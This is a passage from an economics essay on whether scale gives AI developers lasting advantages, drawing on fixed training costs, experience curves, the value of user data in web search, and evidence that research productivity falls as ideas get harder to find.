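The cost is also rising quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate the growth of F if serving costs have grown faster than research costs.

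In the earlier example, a developer with 100 million jobs and a $1 billion model has an average cost of $20. If its next model costs $4 billion and the number of jobs stays the same, its average cost rises to $50, and it needs 400 million jobs to bring that back to $20. A developer whose fixed cost quadruples every year must also quadruple its sales every year to keep its average cost from rising, which is close to what Sutton's model predicts for firms that compete on quality.

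Anthropic seems to see its position in much the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. A developer with this belief can't save money by skipping a generation of models.

Long contracts raise the fixed share of costs further. Chips for serving customers are normally a running cost, but once a developer has reserved them for years ahead, they are effectively a fixed cost. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. About 70 per cent of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully examined was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay that share whether or not it uses the capacity.

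This gives a large developer low costs when its chips are busy and heavy losses when they are idle. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that Anthropic will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. If demand levels off before revenue gets that high, having bought the most capacity will be a disadvantage.

### Whether this leads to concentration

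Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra make the best economic case for this view in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They combine the cost structure described above with economies of scope, which arise when one product serves many purposes. The same model can write code, answer legal questions and tutor children, so its developer can spread the fixed cost F over all those markets, while a specialist has only one.

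Korinek and Vipra then argue that a lead may reinforce itself. A developer with more users collects more data on how people use its models, and one with better models can use them to build the next ones. Compute, data and skilled researchers are all scarce, and the companies that own the cloud data centres also invest in AI developers or compete with them. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, with one firm getting so far ahead that rivals can't catch up. They present this as a future risk and describe competition in 2024 as fierce.

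The best reply is that these claims about costs are right, but the largest developer isn't the only one able to pay. A developer can pay for its next model without large current sales if investors expect large sales later. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, but by June 2026 it had raised $141 billion, $111 billion of it in the previous six months. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that the leading developers' plans would cost far more than their current profits, but that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop them in the near term.

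Developers incur the fixed cost again with each generation, so a smaller developer also gets regular chances to overtake. Switching by customers makes this easier. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a given task. When customers move, the advantage of spreading F over more jobs moves with them. A leader would keep that advantage longer if customers found it hard to leave, or if its users gave it data that rivals couldn't get elsewhere.

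We can also compare two developers of different sizes in the same year, which reflects returns to scale more directly than following one company as it grows. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, or $2.60 of cost for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic was about a third of the size. Epoch AI cites projections that it would lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, or about $2.20 of cost per dollar.

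The Anthropic figure leaves out depreciation and some other items, so the true gap may be smaller or may not exist. OpenAI also had many more free users and may have been spending more for later growth. But if fixed costs strongly favoured the largest developer, OpenAI, with nearly three times the revenue, should have had clearly lower costs per dollar of revenue, and it did not. Fixed costs on this scale probably keep out anyone who can't raise tens of billions of dollars, which would leave a few large developers competing with one another.

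## The view that experience gives the larger producer a lasting advantage

Fixed costs favour a larger producer even if it never improves, but producers usually improve with experience. Workers find quicker ways to do a repeated task, and engineers learn which settings ruin a batch. If this learning depends on how much a firm has made so far, the firm that has made the most should have the lowest costs.

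Economists summarise the pattern in an experience curve:

c(n) = c(1) · n^(−b)

Here c(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and b is an elasticity. When cumulative output (everything the firm has made so far) rises by one per cent, unit cost falls by about b per cent. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b), a fall of 1 − 2^(−b), which is called the learning rate. If b is about 0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent.

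Suppose the first unit costs $1,000, the learning rate is 20 per cent, and one firm has always made twice as many units as its rival.

| Rival's cumulative output | Leader's cumulative output | Rival's unit cost | Leader's unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $1,000 | $800 |
| 100 | 200 | $227 | $182 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | $52 | $41 |

The leader's costs are 20 per cent lower in every row, but the gap in dollars shrinks as both firms make more. To keep its 20 per cent advantage, the leader has to keep selling twice as much as its rival. If each firm in the last row made another 100,000 units, the advantage would fall below 3 per cent. The advantage widens only if lower costs win the leader more than two thirds of new sales. Once the leader had made four times as much as its rival, its costs would be 36 per cent lower.

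The curve implies increasing returns in the strict sense. The total cost of the first n units grows roughly in proportion to n^(1−b), so a firm that spends twice as much at every date makes 2^(1/(1−b)) times as many units. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, that is about 2.8 times as many. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for compute gives the same figure when c is 0.5.

### From aircraft factories to business strategy

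The idea comes from aircraft production. In 1936 Theodore Wright noticed that each aeroplane needed less labour, materials and overheads as a factory made more of them. His estimates led engineers to adopt a "20 percent learning curve", as Benkard (2000) explains in *Learning and Forgetting*. Wright later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War and reportedly used the curve to forecast costs.

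Kenneth Arrow brought learning into the theory of economic growth in 1962. His paper *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, reprinted 1971) starts from the finding that extra capital per worker can't account for the rise in incomes. Arrow proposed that the rise also depends on knowledge, much of which comes from experience. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by nearly 2 per cent a year for 15 years without any new investment. In growth models of this tradition, every firm usually benefits from what any firm learns, so the largest firm gains no advantage.

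The Boston Consulting Group drew a different conclusion. Its founder, Bruce Henderson, recalls in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that an early client had cut its costs for years and was still a marginal competitor. He attributed this to larger competitors being further down the same curve. The group then compared semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated output and found that many prices fell by about 25 per cent with each doubling. It named this pattern the experience curve in 1966. Henderson thought it undermined the usual case for antitrust law, which assumes that small firms can match the costs of large ones.

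The semiconductor figures don't support the view that the larger producer gains a lasting advantage. They relate industry-wide prices to industry-wide output, and prices would fall in the same way if all firms learnt from one another and had identical costs. Henderson also claims that the effect occurs in any business anywhere, and that its absence is almost a sign of mismanagement. If we attribute every exception to mismanagement, no evidence could count against the claim.

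Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, made the strategic argument more precise by modelling an industry in which each firm's unit costs fall as its own accumulated output grows. A sale today is therefore partly an investment, because it makes later units cheaper. 李, in *学習効果と動態的市場競争*, a Japanese paper on learning and competition, summarises one of Spence's results. If a monopolist knows future demand and costs, and values future profits as much as present ones, it should set its price according to what a unit will cost at the end of its planning period, rather than what a unit costs now.

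Suppose a unit costs $100 now and will cost $50 at the end, and the most profitable price, given demand, is twice the marginal cost. A firm that ignored learning would charge $200 today. A firm that followed Spence's rule would charge $100 from the start and make nothing on its first units. A newcomer with higher costs would have to match that price and lose money on every sale until it caught up.

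This strategy can go badly wrong when two firms try to build up volume at the same time. Lockheed's L-1011 airliner competed fiercely with a very similar plane from McDonnell Douglas. Benkard reports that the L-1011 rarely sold for more than its marginal cost, and that the programme lost several billion dollars. Learning also doesn't have to end in monopoly. Several smaller firms can each move down their own learning curve if a firm's costs rise steeply when it tries to produce a lot in a short time, as Anthropic's did when it rented compute at short notice.

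### Ships, airliners and memory chips

The best-known example of learning is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. The hours of labour per ship fell dramatically, and Leonard Rapping attributed this to experience in a 1965 study. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of the yards' investment in equipment and the quality of their ships. He found that estimates of learning depended heavily on whether they accounted for the equipment, and that some of the apparent gain in productivity came at the expense of quality.

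Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, summarise Thompson's result more strongly, saying that extra capital explained most of the improvement. A yard that bought more machinery as it built more ships would seem to be learning even if its workers had learnt nothing. This matters for the larger producer's advantage because a rival can buy machinery much more quickly than it can build up years of practice.

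Experience can also fade. Benkard obtained Lockheed's labour records for each of the 250 L-1011s it built between 1970 and 1984. For the first 112 planes, labour hours followed an ordinary experience curve with a learning rate of about 30 per cent. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, roughly a sixth as many as the first. The hours per plane then rose to a second peak at plane 181, in 1980.

Benkard explains the rise by assuming that each month the firm loses a fixed share of its experience and gains some from the planes it has just built. This version fits the data far better than the ordinary curve, and the best estimate is that Lockheed lost 4 per cent of its experience a month, which would leave 61 per cent after a year. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, so it repeatedly laid people off and had to train others. Its union contract made this worse, because a single vacancy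 could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs.

If experience is lost this quickly, an old lead soon disappears unless the leader keeps producing more than its rival. If the leader starts with experience equivalent to 1,000 planes and its rival with 500, and both then build 20 planes a month, the rival's stock stays at 500, because it gains 20 and loses 20 each month. The leader's stock falls to about 543 after five years. Benkard found a learning rate of up to 40 per cent once he allowed for forgetting. At the top rate, the leader's cost advantage would fall from 40 per cent to 6 per cent over those five years.

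Forgetting may be slower elsewhere. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much lower rates in the wartime shipyards than earlier researchers had reported. But Lockheed also lost experience when it changed its product. Only about 70 per cent carried over to a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage, even though workers built both versions in the same plants.

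Memory chips provide better evidence on how much firms learn from one another. At first, as many as 90 per cent of the chips a factory makes may be faulty, but with practice that share can fall below 10 per cent. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied quarterly shipments by 32 firms over seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on each firm's costs, so they inferred these costs from prices and market shares, using a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce. They found an average learning rate of about 20 per cent.

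A firm learnt about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip made by another firm, in the same country or abroad. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so a typical firm learnt more from its rivals' production than from its own.

Learning from rivals' production greatly reduces the advantage of being larger. Suppose the world has made 1,000 chips, and a firm learns 0.3 times as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own. A firm that has made 100 chips has experience worth 100 + 0.3 × 900, or 370. A firm that has made 200 has experience worth 200 + 0.3 × 800, or 440. If costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience, the larger firm's cost per chip is about 5 per cent lower than the smaller firm's. It would be 20 per cent lower if each firm learnt only from its own production.

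Irwin and Klenow also found that little experience carried over from one generation of chips to the next, with a detectable effect in only two of the seven generations. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied a different kind of memory chip and agreed that firms learn mainly from their own production, but found that experience often carried over between generations. A leader can take part of its advantage into the next product if Gruber's chips are the better guide, but competition largely starts again with each generation if Irwin and Klenow's are.

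The size of the learning effect is also uncertain. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later analysis of the same industry, found less learning after accounting for firms making several types of chip at once. It also found that learning was strongest early in a product's life.

### Whether experience makes costs fall

Cost can fall as cumulative output rises even if nobody learns anything from production. Suppose that better materials cut a product's cost by 10 per cent a year, that the price falls in step, and that customers buy about three per cent more for every one per cent off the price. Sales will then grow by 37 per cent a year, and cumulative output will eventually grow at the same rate. A plot of cost against cumulative output will show a smooth experience curve with a learning rate of 21 per cent, even though the falling costs caused the rise in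 output.

Technology may also improve for reasons unrelated to the product, such as advances in another industry. Researchers can try to allow for this by including a steady time trend alongside experience. However, when output grows at a constant percentage rate, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in almost a straight line over time, so researchers can't statistically separate the effect of experience from the time trend.

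Lafond and colleagues used the Second World War to get around both problems. The armed forces ordered equipment because they needed it in battle, not because it had become cheaper. Orders also rose rapidly and then dropped, so cumulative output did not grow at a steady rate. For example, Ford's output of one model of armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, yet labour hours per car continued to fall.

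The learning rates in the table are estimates based on three sets of data: monthly labour hours for 152 series covering ships, aircraft and vehicles; unit costs for more than 500 military products; and price indices for War Department contracts.

| Data | Learning rate, experience only | Learning rate, with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
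| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally. Experience seems to reduce costs, but estimates that leave out the trend exaggerate its effect. With a learning rate of 4 per cent, a firm that has made twice as much as its rival has only a 4 per cent cost advantage. The products also varied widely, and once the trend is included, the estimate for contract prices is too imprecise to rule out that experience had no effect.

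Their figures can't separate the effect of practice from the effects of research or new machinery that expanded along with production. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied wartime aircraft plants. The military's changing need for bombers or fighters shifted demand between plants for reasons unrelated to their efficiency. When orders rose, productivity increased mostly at plants already short of capacity, which improved their production methods, contracted work out and reduced absenteeism. They improved because they had more orders than they could easily fill, which could happen at a small firm as well as a large one.

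### What an AI enterprise learns from operating

An AI developer can learn from its users' requests which tasks people want done. When a user corrects an answer or accepts a suggested piece of code, the developer gets feedback it can use to train the next model. Running a model on a large scale also gives engineers more chances to find where chips sit idle and to make each job cheaper. Korinek and Vipra argue that a lead may reinforce itself, partly because of the first two kinds of learning.

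Some causes of forgetting at Lockheed don't apply to AI developers. A developer can keep records of past use, if its users and the law allow it, and train every later model on them. It can also transfer what one model has learnt to every running copy, whereas Lockheed had to train each worker separately. But the records may lose value as models improve, because users' corrections of an old model's mistakes are of little help to a new model that no longer makes them.

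In *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, Solow distinguishes between gradual improvement through practice and innovations that arrive at random and reduce the labour needed all at once. A new training method could similarly put a less experienced developer ahead, even if the leader had learnt a great deal from running its older models.

We can't tell from Anthropic's accounts how much it has learnt from operating, because practice is only one of several possible reasons it came to earn more from each dollar of running compute. A single company's accounts contain nothing like a wartime shock that would let us separate the causes. A more direct test would be to train the same model with and without the developer's usage data, then compare the results.

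#### Evidence from web search

Researchers have measured the value of user data more directly in web search. Google has about 90 per cent of the world market, and competition authorities have argued that its records of what people search for and click on help keep rivals behind. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) estimates what those records would be worth to Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

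The researchers took a random sample of 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered into Bing during the previous year, and followed them for the next year. As people began to use each term, Bing collected more data about which results they wanted. The researchers measured relevance by how often users clicked on the top result.

Clicks can change for other reasons. Someone who searches for a news event on the first day may want to read about it, while someone who searches a month later may only want the date. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicks that they could attribute to Bing putting a different result at the top.

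The researchers found that each doubling in the number of searches improved the results by about half a percentage point. Going from 100 searches to 200 therefore helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. An engine with twice its rival's data has a roughly constant lead in quality, much as a firm with twice its rival's output has a constant advantage on the experience curve. The researchers estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate of clicks on the top result from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

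That improvement would win Bing very few users. In a separate field experiment with 2,354 people, Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks, and reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for part of this group. The reversal reduced Bing's market share by 3.4 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, although the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Combining the experiment with their estimates from Bing's records, they estimated that giving Bing all of Google's data would leave Google's share of the American desktop market unchanged at 88.9 per cent.

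Lack of experience with Bing mattered much more. A third of the people who accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks chose to stay with it afterwards. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent if users knew how good each engine was, paid attention to the choice and could switch without effort. Google therefore gains a good deal from being the engine people already use, but little of that gain comes from learning more about them.

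Allcott and colleagues call their estimate of the value of data more speculative than their other findings, because it rests on strong assumptions and on new search terms only. It may also understate what AI developers can learn. A click is weak evidence of whether the user found what they wanted, whereas a coding assistant can often check whether the program it wrote passed its tests. What a model learns from one user's problem may also help it with many others. The researchers checked whether data on one search term improved results for others, and this made little difference, but a language model probably generalises more than a search engine's rankings do.

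AI customers may also respond more strongly to quality than web searchers do, since companies often switch between models. An AI developer that learnt more from its users would then gain more customers than Bing would by doing the same, and so more data to learn from. But they would leave just as readily if a rival built a better model through research or extra compute, and the rival would then collect their usage data.

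## The view that ideas are getting harder to find

A larger enterprise can do more research, but its gain depends on how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. In Romer's 1990 model, where λ is one and β is zero, research doesn't get harder, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the percentage growth rate of technology.

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that productivity growth had not sped up, although the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. If Romer's model were right, productivity should have been growing more than five times as fast. A larger population accounts for only part of the increase in researchers, since the share of American workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of one per cent (Jones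 2002).

Jones kept Romer's nonrival ideas but let β be greater than zero, so that each advance makes the next one harder. The long-run growth rate then depends on population growth rather than population size, because research effort can't grow faster than the population for ever. Jones (1998) explains in *Growth* that models with nonrival ideas generally give a larger population some advantage, either in the long-run growth rate or in the long-run level of income. In Jones's model, the advantage is in the level of income.

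Several economists replied that national totals can mislead. Suppose an economy grows from 100 researchers and ten products to 200 researchers and twenty products. Each product still has ten researchers, and if each keeps improving at the same rate, the totals would show twice the research and no faster growth, even though research on any one product was as productive as ever. To find out whether this had happened, economists needed to measure research productivity for individual products.

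### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. They did this for computer chips, crops, medicines and individual firms, as well as for the whole American economy.

They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of male college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, rather than by counting researchers directly. Clancy (2023) gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, an essay for the OECD. If an industry spends $20 million on research when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million when they earn $80,000, its research effort is 1,000 scientists both times. This measure includes spending on laboratory equipment, and it gives less weight to weaker researchers if they earn less.

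For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Growth has slowed by less than a factor of two, so nearly all of the fall comes from research effort that increased without speeding up growth. At this rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, and the United States has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same pace.

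Their clearest case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They added up research spending by 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, but the doublings came no faster. Different ways of counting research at companies that also make other products give increases from 8-fold to 26-fold. For Intel alone the increase is nearly 350-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the ideas behind its early chips presumably came from elsewhere.

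Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat on American farms roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year. Research on better seeds grew far more between 1969 and 2009, by a factor of 6 for wheat and 23 for corn. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection makes the increases much smaller. On this broader measure, research productivity for cotton rose slightly, a rare exception in these results.

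In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the number of new drugs approved each year with pharmaceutical companies' research spending. Measured by the number of researchers it could hire, that spending rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while drugs approved per researcher fell by a factor of five. They also estimated that each published clinical trial on cancer saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one by 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which suggests that ideas in a young field may get easier to find before they get harder. Published trials are an imperfect measure of research effort, because researchers may have begun to publish more of the trials they ran.

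The evidence on firms is the most relevant to the size of an enterprise. Bloom and colleagues studied publicly traded American companies that reported research spending. Among 469 firms followed for three decades, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8 on average, while growth in sales per unit of research fell by a factor of 9.2. Fewer than one firm in twenty had roughly constant research productivity, though between 12 and 22 per cent had rising productivity, depending on how many decades the comparison covered. The average decline may overstate how much harder ideas had become to find, because a young company that goes from 5 to 50 per cent of its market can't do so again, however good its researchers are.

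#### How steeply returns fall in each case

If we assume that λ is one, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth in technology. For chips, a fall of 6.8 per cent and growth of 35 per cent (a doubling every two years, compounded continuously) give a β of about 0.2. The last column of the table shows how much better the technology would eventually be, given these estimates of β, if research effort had been twice as large at every date.

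| Case | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | Technology with twice the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | 1.2 times |
| Transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 32 times |
| Corn yields | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 1.1 times |
| Soybean yields | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 | 1.1 times |
| Cotton yields | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 | 1.3 times |
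| Wheat yields | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 | 1.1 times |
| Firms' sales | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 | 1.9 times |

The crop figures include only seed research. Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine, because life expectancy rises by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage.

Research productivity fell slightly faster for chips than for the whole economy, but β is far lower for chips because they improved much more. Each doubling of transistor density cut research productivity by about 13 per cent, whereas each doubling of the economy's technology cut it by about 90 per cent. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough for firms to keep expanding their research despite falling returns.

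A factor of 32 doesn't mean customers would get 32 times the value, because twice as many transistors may make a computer much less than twice as useful. In that case θ, the elasticity of output with respect to technology, is below one. But the range in the table is still very wide. If AI research is more like chip design than corn breeding, an AI enterprise has much more to gain from being large.

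### What harder ideas do to increasing returns

Suppose an enterprise's research effort R never changes. We can rearrange the idea production function as A^(β−1) dA = δ R^λ dt, and integrating both sides gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδ R^λ t

where A₀ is the level of technology at the start and t is the number of years since. As time passes the starting level matters less and less, and A^β becomes proportional to R^λ t. With twice the effort, A^β ends up 2^λ times as high, so A ends up 2^(λ/β) times as high, which is 2^r.

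In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy. The table applies these values to two enterprises that start with equal technology and never share ideas. The larger does twice as much research as the smaller, whose technology initially grows by 1.25 per cent a year.

| Years | Smaller enterprise's technology | Larger enterprise's technology | Ratio | Smaller one's growth rate | Larger one's growth rate |
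|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25% | 2.10% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 0.96% | 1.40% |
| 50 | 1.46 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 0.50% | 0.60% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 2.12 | 1.19 | 0.31% | 0.35% |
| 500 | 3.17 | 3.90 | 1.23 | 0.08% | 0.08% |

The larger enterprise starts out growing 68 per cent faster. But it soon reaches harder problems, and after a century the two growth rates are almost the same. Both approach 1/(βt), which doesn't contain R, so size has no effect on growth in the long run. Size does permanently raise the level of technology, and the larger enterprise's level approaches 1.24 times the smaller one's.

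If θ is one and the larger enterprise also has twice the chips and workers in production, it eventually produces 2.48 times the output, whereas the workshop that doubled its ideas along with everything else produced four times as much. Increasing returns are therefore smaller when ideas get harder to find, but they don't disappear. Even if β were 10, twice the resources would eventually produce about 2.1 times the output.

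The advantage takes decades to appear in this example only because technology improves slowly. The advantage depends on how far technology has advanced, so an AI developer whose technology improved quickly would go through the same stages much sooner.

Bloom and colleagues see their results as compatible with Romer's view of ideas. They point out that if research productivity were constant, growth could continue even if ideas were rival. When research productivity falls, an economy can sustain growth in income per person only because any number of people can use each new idea, so being able to reuse an idea without rediscovering it matters more as ideas get harder to find.

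#### Why the estimate of r is firmer than λ or β

We can't easily tell from historical data whether growth per researcher fell because researchers duplicated one another's work or because the remaining ideas were harder to find. The estimate of β therefore depends on the value chosen for λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a β for the whole economy of 3.1 if λ is 1 and 2.4 if λ is 0.75.

The ratio r hardly changes, however. It is about 0.32 with the first pair of values and 0.31 with the second. When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that technology grows by 1.25 per cent a year and research effort by 4 per cent, which gives 0.31. The same calculation for chips gives about 5, whatever λ is.

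The estimate of r therefore also depends on how well research is measured. If half of what firms report as research had always been unrelated to improving technology, the measured level of effort would be wrong but r would be unaffected. But if that share rose over time, useful research would have grown more slowly than reported research, and the true r would be higher than the estimate.

#### How many years ahead the larger enterprise is

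So far, research effort has been constant. If instead two enterprises expand their research at the same steady rate, and one always does twice as much as the other, the larger one is doing today what the smaller one will be doing once its own effort has doubled. The larger one's whole history is the same as the smaller one's, but earlier, so its lead in time is the time it takes research effort to double. Neither λ nor β affects this lead.

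Research effort on chips doubled about every ten years, so an industry with twice the researchers would have been ten years ahead. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been roughly quadrupling every year, or doubling every six months. If the research effort of AI developers grows at that pace, an enterprise that does twice as much research as its rival is only six months ahead. The value of that lead depends on how fast the technology is improving.

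### Whether percentage growth is the right test

Some critics accept the data but reject the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. Clancy uses American corn to explain the disagreement. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose from about 100 bushels an acre to about 150, gaining about 1.5 bushels every year. That was a gain of 1.5 per cent at the start of the period but 1 per cent at the end. Bloom and colleagues would count the smaller percentage gain as a fall in research productivity, while their critics would say that the researchers were as productive as ever because they added as many bushels each year.

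Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, likewise questions the choice of steady percentage growth as the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording, saying that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They define an idea as whatever raises technology by a fixed percentage because most models of economic growth assume that constant research effort produces constant percentage growth.

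The choice of benchmark doesn't affect returns to scale. When β is one, the idea production function gives constant absolute gains from constant effort. If λ is also one, an enterprise with twice the research eventually has twice the technology, whether or not we say that its ideas got harder to find. The value of β does matter, and the corn example is more worrying in that respect. Bloom and colleagues get a β of 7.2 when they count research on corn seeds and 4.5 when they add crop protection. Clancy's figures for agricultural research as a whole imply a β of about one. The estimate depends heavily on which research we think produced the higher yields.

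A different objection is that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology. Clancy cites Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel, who argue that measuring improvements to existing products misses this. For example, people invented the car instead of breeding faster horses. Research on each technology may run into diminishing returns while research as a whole stays productive, because researchers keep moving to newer fields.

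The figures for the whole economy are a partial answer, because they should include the gains from new kinds of product and they also show research productivity falling. Medical research has also produced many new kinds of treatment, yet each year of life saved has taken more and more trials. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research on entirely new products could be as productive as ever if all the extra researchers had gone into improving old ones. They think this is unlikely, because firms would have had good reason to move researchers to the more productive work.

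Total factor productivity is a crude measure of technology, however, because it also changes for reasons that have little to do with research. Clancy reports that Vollrath attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to people spending more of their income on services and moving house less often. Clancy nevertheless finds few exceptions to the general pattern, including in studies of science rather than technology. For example, before the 1970s nearly 90 per cent of Nobel prizes in the sciences went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, but that share has since fallen to about half. This could mean that recent discoveries are less important, or that committees now have a longer queue of old discoveries to reward.

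### Whether weaker researchers or weaker firms are to blame

Research productivity can fall even if ideas are no harder to find, because a country that trains more researchers may have to recruit less able ones. In a 2024 paper that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, Ekerdt and Wu argue that the most able people go into research first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. They argue that this decline accounts for about half of the apparent diminishing returns from adding more researchers at one time.

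Bloom and colleagues' measure should correct for some of this, because weaker researchers usually earn less and so count for less. The correction is incomplete if pay doesn't closely follow research ability. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, the decline in ability is part of the reason λ is below one.

An enterprise that runs AI researchers would not have this problem, because the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. If falling ability explains half of the gap between λ = 0.75 and λ = 1, then λ for AI researchers would be about 0.875. With β still at 2.4, r would rise from 0.31 to 0.36, and an enterprise with twice the resources would have 2.57 times the output rather than 2.48. The correction therefore favours larger AI enterprises only slightly.

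*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges this view more fundamentally, using 45 years of data on the patents of all American firms to examine separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. Patents per unit of research have risen on average, and the percentage increase in patents that a firm gets from one per cent more research has stayed flat or risen. Firms with faster growth in patents also have faster growth in output per worker, and this link has been fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents don't account for has declined.

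Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, since firms may file more of them to block competitors or split one invention into several applications. But if most patents had become trivial, we would expect their link with productivity growth to have weakened, and it hasn't. The two sets of findings are also compatible. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. If a researcher produces as many patents as before but each brings a smaller percentage gain, the researcher is less productive by their measure but equally productive by that of Fort and colleagues.

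The difference matters for anyone who wants to use AI to do research on a large scale. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that, if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is more and better researchers, which AI could supply. If Fort and colleagues are right, extra researchers would produce more ideas without removing whatever is holding growth back. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. An AI enterprise could have the same problem if it made discoveries faster than it could turn them into products people buy.

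The findings of Fort and colleagues, though, imply higher returns to scale, which favour the larger enterprise. Suppose research alone would have raised the economy's technology by 1.75 per cent a year, but something unrelated to research reduced that growth by half a percentage point. Dividing the observed 1.25 per cent by the growth of research effort would give an r of 0.31, but the true value would be 0.44. At that value, doubling an enterprise's resources would multiply its output by about 2.7. The half-point loss would slow large and small enterprises alike, so it would not change the ratio of their outputs.

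The institutions that pay for research could also be at fault. Clancy lists suggestions that companies do less basic science than they used to, that the scientific workforce has aged, and that researchers choose topics that will earn citations. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be doing more research to defend their market position than to improve their products. Large enterprises would be especially prone to this because they have more to defend. A new AI enterprise might avoid some of these problems, in which case the research productivity of older firms would understate its prospects.

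### Problems that come to an end

In the idea production function, technology can always improve, even if progress becomes extremely slow. But some real problems have a final answer, such as the minimum number of comparisons a computer needs to sort a list by comparing two items at a time.

A simple sorting method compares every item with every other, which takes 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000 items. A better one, merge sort, repeatedly splits the list in half and then merges the sorted pieces. It takes at most 8,977 comparisons for the same list.

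No method of this kind can guarantee to finish in fewer than 8,530 comparisons. The items could start in any of 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 orders, and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of the orders still possible. It takes 8,530 halvings to get down to one.

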